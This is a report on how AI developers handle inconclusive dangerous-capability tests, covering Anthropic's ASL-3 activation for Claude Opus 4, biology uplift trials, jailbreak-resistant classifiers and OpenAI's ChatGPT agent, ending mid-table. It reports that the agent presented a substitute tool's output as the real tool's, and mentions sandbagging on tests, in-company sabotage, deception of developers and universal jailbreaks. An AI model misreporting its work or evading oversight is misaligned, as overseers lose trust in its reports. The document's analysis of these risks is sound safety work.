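# Assuming an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold instead of testing it to the limit

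## Thresholds, elicitation and assuming a crossing

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test each new one before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Often the model falls far short of these abilities, and the company releases it. Sometimes the results are worrying but inconclusive. For example, a model may answer virology questions as well as a specialist, but nobody knows whether it could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work needed to make a weapon. The developer can then run harder and more realistic tests until it has an upper bound on what a determined misuser could get from the model. Or it can assume that the model has the dangerous ability and release it with the stronger protections that ability would require.

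A developer makes a precautionary classification when it assumes a model has a dangerous ability that testing has neither shown nor ruled out. Anthropic made one for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google soon did the same for their own models.

The choice is fairly formal because the large developers have written down in advance what they will do once a model becomes dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had a policy by December 2025 and that nine had based theirs on capability thresholds. Governments have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's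 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting measurable tiers of risk.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer decides in advance will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as filtering its output, acting against accounts that misuse it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are similar.

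| Threshold | Ability | Baseline for comparison | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining CBRN weapons and using them | Online resources of 2023 | ASL-3: safeguards against misuse, and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
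| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Safeguards with a written case that they suffice, and security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |

All these thresholds concern uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. Each threshold describes what certain people could do in the world, which the developer has to infer from test scores. Anthropic had in mind attackers who had funding and up to a year to work but started with no expertise. It conceded in a note that the comparison with existing resources is hard to make in practice.

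The companies differ in how they use test results to make decisions. Anthropic kept its models at a default standard, ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), for as long as they qualified for it. It set a more severe threshold than CBRN-3, called CBRN-4, for substantial help to state weapons programmes, and expected CBRN-4 to require an ASL-4 standard, which it had not yet written.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each field that it tracks. High applies to abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Critical, the more severe threshold, applies to abilities that open a new route to such harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach it even during development. Staff first run automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can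 conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still classifying models under this framework in September 2026, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

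Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one, as an early warning that a model may soon reach the level or may already have reached it. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which in most cases will consist of safeguards. If the model still looks far from the level, Google DeepMind may reset the alert instead.

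### Elicitation, and what a failed test proves

A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, and seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey address it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure, so testers use a variant that hardly ever refuses. They vary the wording of the task, give worked examples and have the model reason step by step. They add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a long task in stages, and they allow more computing time per answer. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material close to the task.

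To show that a model was safe under the default standard, Anthropic's researchers had to demonstrate that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. They had to assume that outsiders might break the model's refusals or steal its weights, and so had to test versions without the safety training. Anthropic required at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and calls for more fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

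*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that testers should match their elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers would realistically invest and could realistically obtain. If a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, testers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier work. After a large jump in capability, they may need to experiment much more.

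Even so, showing that a model is below a threshold takes more evidence than showing that it has reached it. Let *c* be the most that a capable misuser could get from the model on some task, *m* the best result that testers obtained, and *T* the threshold, all on one scale. Luck aside, testers cannot get more from the model than it is capable of, so *m* ≤ *c*. If *m* ≥ *T*, then *c* ≥ *T*, and the model has the ability. If *m* < *T*, testers can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if they can also show that the shortfall, *c* − *m*, is at most some *g* for which *m* + *g* < *T*. Testing with a large shortfall is called under-elicitation, and upper-bound elicitation is the attempt to make *g* small and justify its value.

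Nobody has a reliable way to compute *g*. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because a tool was faulty, the prompt was poor, the sample was too small or the model underperformed on purpose. It may also fail today and succeed in six months, once users have found better techniques. A failed test can therefore be strong evidence that an ability is absent, but it cannot prove it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's first policy set fixed numbers, including a sixfold buffer and a rule to use 1% of compute for elicitation. The company dropped them in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models in 2025 was one attempt to measure the shortfall directly.

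Passing a test also proves less than it seems to, because testers usually have to replace the dangerous task, for legal and safety reasons, with substitutes such as question sets, harmless organisms or simulated networks. A model that passes has shown the ability tested, but testers must still infer whether a novice could use the model to build a weapon. Even the most realistic trials can overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a study that gives novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal has already removed some of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

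Developers tend to become unsure whether a model is dangerous partway through a series of increasingly demanding assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum's report describes. Testers first compare the new model on standard benchmarks with an older one already judged safe, which takes days. They then spend between a few days and a couple of weeks testing for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts believe people would need to cause a catastrophe but now lack. As long as the model clearly lacks one of these skills, the developer has a reason to think it safe. Once the model has them all, that reason is gone, but no one has shown that the model is dangerous. The most demanding assessments simulate a whole threat, for example through a controlled trial in which novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model. The Forum calls such trials extremely resource-intensive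 and doubts that developers could run one for every model. When a model has passed every bottleneck test, the Forum considers it acceptable either to run a simulation or to put precautionary safeguards in place. Its report describes the practice of its own members, so it is better evidence of what companies do than of what they should do.

### Inability and safeguards

The choice reflects two arguments for releasing a model. The first is that the model cannot do the harm, even when a skilled person tries to misuse it with every safeguard removed. This is called an inability argument in the 2024 literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments, open to assessment, that a system's risks are acceptable. The second is that the model may well be able to do the harm, but safeguards will keep people from using it that way.

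The policies allow both. Under Anthropic's rules, a model could be released either because it was far enough from the thresholds or because the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that has reached no critical level, or of one that has but whose safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. An earlier version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), applied the same two claims to models that might deceive their developers: either the model is incapable of seriously undermining human control, or monitoring is good enough to catch it.

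For years, companies justified deploying their models by arguing that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it expected this to end soon. With precautionary classification, a developer stops trying to show that the model is incapable, even though that argument may still hold, and instead has to show that its protections work.

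Meeting the ASL-3 requirements takes substantial work. Anthropic required attack exercises showing that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also required a way to find and repair breaches quickly, and a description, written beforehand, of the evidence that would show acceptable operation. It expected 5–10% of all employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

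Attackers' failure to break a filter supports the safeguards argument but does not prove that nobody can break it, just as a failed capability test does not prove that a model lacks the capability. The main advantage of relying on safeguards is that a developer hosting the model can monitor its use, notice a breach and patch it, whereas a mistaken judgement of inability might come to light only through the harm itself. This advantage disappears with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Anthropic noted that its attack exercises might be impossible to pass once the weights were public, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. A developer that wants to publish weights must therefore argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that the release adds little to what is already available.

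### Who has to prove what

If the evidence runs out before anyone reaches a conclusion, the result depends on who had to prove the point. Anthropic's policy of 2024–25, which the company rewrote in 2026, put the burden on the claim of safety. In October 2024 Anthropic gave up its earlier system of tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or trigger too early, and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. The case had to cover four things:

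- the most likely and most consequential ways in which people could misuse the model;
- strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills;
- elicitation to the standard of a realistic attacker;
- an informal forecast of how much better the model would do by the next round of testing.

If the company could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that there might be a substantial period, as there later was, in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

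The rule is strict, but its central term, "sufficiently", has no number attached. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model met the standard. The board and an outside trust received the decision and the reasoning behind it. Still, the stronger safeguards are the default, so a company that tested carelessly would have a weak case for going without them and would have to apply them.

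The other two frameworks contain no such default. When a model stays under the warning scores on OpenAI's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold, and if the group is unsure, it can ask for more research. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold, before any formal finding. Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has not reached any critical level, and it relies on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level as a safety margin. If either framework is read literally, poor elicitation could produce a low score and therefore no new obligation. Both companies have nonetheless made precautionary classifications, which their frameworks did not require.

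A developer that assumes a crossing still has to test its model. Under Anthropic's rule the full assessment came first, and the company assumed a crossing only if that assessment failed to establish safety. The developer skips the further work that might have settled the question, such as a large trial with novices or much longer elicitation. It must then find out whether the model has passed the next threshold, so it still relies on an inability argument, but for a higher level of capability. Anthropic had to confirm by a follow-up assessment that ASL-4 was unnecessary, and the ASL-3 safeguards depended on the answer. They were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, because Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would give such attackers no meaningful help.

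## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 activation

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its default standard, because it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But the model did better than earlier ones on proxy tasks for bioweapons work, and people who used it in trials gained some uplift. Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon.

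After that launch, the company decided to release its next most advanced model under ASL-3 protections, even if nobody had yet determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons, neither of which depends on how dangerous the model turned out to be. The company wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it had to, and it expected to revise them many times and wanted to start practising.

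Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, together with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. The company said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, that it was still testing, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below it. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo that Anthropic did not know for sure that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

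It is a little unclear how voluntary the activation was. Anthropic presented the step as permitted by its policy, a way to "err on the side of caution." But the same policy required ASL-3 if the company could not make its case for safety, and by May it could not do so for Opus 4. Anthropic seems to have made a voluntary choice early in the year that the test results later made compulsory. Because work on the safeguards had started early, the inconclusive result did not delay the launch. Without the safeguards, the policy would have required interim measures giving the same level of assurance, or withdrawal of the model.

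### The biological tests

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse harmful requests. The report to the decision-makers included every version's scores, so that a strength in one version would count even if the final model lacked it. One internal team ran the tests and wrote the report, and a second team criticised it.

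Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models divides dangerous-capability tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A poor result on a rule-out test shows that the model is below a threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and is harder to build because it usually involves a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and Opus 4 did too well on some of them for the company to conclude that it was below the threshold.

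Nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

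The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11), and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.53 under the same rubric. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one error that counted as a critical failure.

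Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of about 2.9.

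The trial may also have understated or overstated the danger. Participants had two days, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's threshold have up to a year, so a patient person could probably get more out of the model than the trial recorded. But participants only had to write a plan, not obtain materials, work in a laboratory or keep going after failures. Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real thing and said that applying a similar threshold to them was conservative.

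Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development, using both normal and helpful-only versions. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked them for a written judgement on whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. The testers reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but that it still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

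In a third set of tests, the models worked as agents, with tools, on two long virology tasks. Each task combined designing a workflow with writing laboratory protocols, and a model had to get every subtask right to succeed. Anthropic had set a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 level of ability and one above 80% as ruling it in, with further evaluation needed for anything between. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, with five attempts allowed at each. Anthropic said that these results increased its concern, but it did not treat the one score above 80% as conclusive.

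The other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
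| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | As good as experts on more than 80% | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by synthesis companies | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills, four question sets | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level on three |

Some of these results are weak evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored the experts on the virology questions, so that test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Human markers graded the knowledge questions, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. The DNA screening result is more reassuring, because each model could produce a design that assembled correctly or one that evaded screening, but none could produce one that did both.

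### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on most of these measures, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to need stronger safeguards. Its uplift ratio was only slightly higher than the older model's. Deloitte's testers found the two Sonnet models about equally helpful, and both clearly less helpful than Opus 4.

Sonnet 4's clearance is less secure than the contrast with Opus 4 suggests. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic observed only that the model was below the threshold for ruling the ability in, which does not rule it out. The weapons-planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

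The argument for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 therefore rested largely on its resemblance to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released under that standard. This is reasonable if the earlier clearance was right and the differences between the models are small, but an error about Claude 3.7 Sonnet would carry over to Sonnet 4.

### Whether such tests measure the risk

Three weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but thought this was largely because the tests provided so little evidence either way. The tests did show that the risk was plausible, so Ho and Berg considered Anthropic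 "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

Benchmarks, which are question sets that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had rapidly caught up with or overtaken human experts on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg considered a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but found a high score very hard to interpret. For example, one common benchmark tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the virology questions with images, which experts wrote to test practical know-how that is hard to find online.

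Tests other than public benchmarks are harder for outsiders to judge because developers publish so few details about them. In the weapons-planning trial, Anthropic's upper mark was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores above 100% were possible, since Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of scores. In an exchange reproduced in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, someone apparently replying for Anthropic conceded that the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said the company measured uplift in several ways. If scores do stop at 100%, no model could have scored more than four times the control group's result. No model could then have reached the upper mark, and only the lower one was useful.

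Anthropic had also set an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the model group could not have reached it either, because it would have needed a score of 105%.

Ho and Berg considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the risk, but neither seemed decisive to them. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by doing and which a text-based trial cannot measure. Virologists, however, do not appear to rank hand skills far above the other obstacles. The second is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, but quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. Still, Ho and Berg thought that only physical trials were likely to answer the sceptics.

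Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without the model, which suggests that a lack of hands-on laboratory skills may be less of a barrier than many assume. The pilot was too small and its protocols too easy to support much of a conclusion either way, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory study.

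Ho and Berg noted that developers have a reason to under-report dangerous abilities or test for them too lightly, since a finding of danger brings extra work and friction. This worry applies less to Opus 4, where Anthropic reached the conclusion that made more work for itself, than to Sonnet 4, where it reached the easier one. Anthropic did publish more than its competitors. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with more detail on each. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one that Meta ran for Llama 3.

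### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections on the expectation that an attacker without expertise would need sustained help from the model, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. Since the model normally refuses such questions, the attacker would need a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the refusals. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field and still yields accurate, detailed answers. Anthropic mainly aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to detect them quickly once someone found one.

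The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan what users send and what Claude writes and block dangerous material as it appears. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, permissible uses close to the threat, and clearly harmless uses. It then had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Early tests suggested that the classifiers would only moderately increase the computing power needed.

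At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse. Around the new model's launch, outside testers publicised attacks on it that concerned chemistry, which the strongest protections did not cover.

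Other measures supported the classifiers:

- Slower and more accurate monitoring software looked through past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed.
- A bounty programme paid people who reported universal jailbreaks.
- Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
- Organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking, after Anthropic had checked their legitimacy, security and record of compliance.

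The bounties ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. By launch, the programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched after paying $25,000 for it. Anthropic said it could often adjust the classifiers to deal with a new attack in one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months.

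To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice elsewhere, such as allowing only approved software to run on company machines. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The access expired after a limited time. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would force a thief to spend a long time copying them, giving the company a better chance of noticing. Anthropic described this control as preliminary. It had 5.2% of its employees working on security and related tasks, just inside the 5–10% range it had set.

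The evidence that the classifiers worked was good but indirect. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Most of their answers were less detailed than those of an unprotected model, probably in part because they moved on as soon as an answer passed. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, and the company acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat.

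Anthropic also had to interpret its own standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It considered and rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every route or stop every attempt. It admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help, and against kinds of weapon it had not focused on. It thought these cases were less likely, but was not certain.

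This interpretation seems defensible, since no developer could meet the strictest one. But it means that Anthropic had to make judgement calls about both the model and its safeguards. It could not say with confidence whether the model had the dangerous ability, or quantify how far the safeguards reduced the risk.

### Whether the question was ever settled

Anthropic called the activation provisional and said it would keep evaluating Opus 4. In September 2025 it still described the activation as precautionary and reported no conclusion about whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. The company does not appear to have published one since.

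Instead, Anthropic turned to later models and the next threshold. The biology section of the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the updated model Claude Opus 4.1, lists the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and the automated ASL-3 tests after them as additional. A developer that already has the safeguards running and expects its next model to be more capable has little to gain from establishing that the previous one fell slightly short of needing them.

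Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections as a provisional measure in 2025, and they became routine. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company still commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Biology classifiers were still in use on Claude Fable 5, a much later model. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it retrained them after launch to block far fewer harmless requests, and that a less capable model answers the requests they do block.

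### Changes to the policy before the launch

Anthropic was now relying on its safeguards, but on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the security standard. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to protect model weights against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders." The second term covers anyone inside the company who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

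Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It argued that the biological threat behind CBRN-3 involves many people getting access to an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and the relatively few employees who could steal the weights do not change the risk much. A threshold for automated AI research also required ASL-3 security. Anthropic argued that the danger at that threshold generally comes from an AI system sabotaging work inside the company and does not depend on theft.

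AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objected the day after the launch in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the kind of access in question, and it might be a large share of the technical staff. Outside criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so security that fails against insiders may also fail against them. Greenblatt also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, by which time the weights could be far more valuable to steal.

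The timing also raised the suspicion, which outsiders could not check, that Anthropic had been in breach of its policy until it changed the wording. That would be the case if, before 14 May, it had concluded that it could not rule out the threshold and its controls did not meet the old standard. Greenblatt allowed that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up.

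Anthropic's argument is fairly strong if only biological weapons are considered, and Greenblatt had some sympathy with it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum is a more likely route to mass misuse than a rogue engineer. The argument is weaker as a defence of the timing, because the company had known for months that its next leading model would come out under ASL-3 and could have made the same case well before the standard was about to apply.

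A second complaint was about ASL-4, the next level up. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reported on the day of the launch that the company had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the specific test results that would serve as warning signs.

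Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 had some basis, because the company had a written CBRN-4 threshold and tests for it. But one of those tests, on creative biology, had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic used it only as weak evidence, by comparing the new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A warning sign fixed in advance would have left less to judgement. The company had withdrawn the promise openly, though not prominently, in its March 2025 change log. It said there that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

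A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated the model as if it had reached ASL-3. Under the 2025 policy, the company would "act as though" the model had passed the threshold, which suggests that a promise tied to reaching a level should also apply when the company assumes the model has reached it. But the policy left open whether making that assumption brought any commitments beyond the stronger safeguards and the follow-up assessment.

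## ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

For eight weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was the only large developer treating a released model as possibly past a biological threshold. Three others followed within the next five weeks. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards on 1 August. On 20 August, xAI wrote that Grok 4 exceeded human experts in biology and that the company had added filters. None of these companies had shown that its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

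### OpenAI's reasons for the High classification

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, was below the High threshold. But OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and expected them to cross the threshold soon. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

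ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family as o3, can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks using a person's own files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but was treating the launch as High as a precaution. The classification covers chemistry too, but OpenAI mainly tests biology, where it thinks the potential harm is greater, and uses those results for both.

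The agent was slightly better than predecessors that were already close to the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor, but that several together could take a model past it. Comparing each model only with the one before can miss this, because a developer could keep clearing models indefinitely on the grounds that each is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic had relied on this kind of comparison when it cleared Claude Sonnet 4 in May. OpenAI's argument does not establish at which step in the series, which also included o3, a developer should start to worry.

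Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said more forcefully that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). He argued that materials are easier to get for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap.

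### How the agent compared with o3

The agent did about as well as o3 on most of the biology tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied some of the tests, and its staff tried a version of the agent trained not to refuse.

| Test | Agent compared with o3 | Agent compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better | Above the average of 40% |
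| 108 questions on correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Better | Below the median of 42% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | No better | Above 63%, the 80th-percentile expert's score, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| SecureBio: 15 virology questions that o3 usually fails | Failed them too | At least one expert had answered each correctly |
| SecureBio: ten literature-search questions that o3 usually fails | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | No direct comparison |

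Even on the protocol questions, the agent leads o3 only when compared with o3's revised score. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. It later removed more cases in which the model might have looked up the answer, and o3's score fell. So when OpenAI left o3 below High, o3's published score on this test was higher than the agent's would later be.

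SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that benefit little from finding and comparing many sources, and better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot. It also cited obscure papers more accurately. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that they could combine background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single request more effectively than with earlier models.

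The size of the agent's lead over o3 is hard to judge. SecureBio chose the ten literature-search questions partly because o3 usually failed them, which would tend to exaggerate the lead. The agent scored below o3 on two other question sets, but the product had apparently changed during testing and was answering after one short burst of reasoning. In another task, the agent could not install biological design software, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's.

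OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. Because the High threshold is about novices, this is weaker evidence for it than the rating alone suggests. However, the specialists warned that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

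### The trial with novices

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it tested the product with its safeguards in place, so it could not show what the underlying model was capable of. After a pilot round to check the method, a vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and technology other than biology. Each participant took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and one with ChatGPT agent available. The quizzes asked for 10–15 long answers about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin.

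| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
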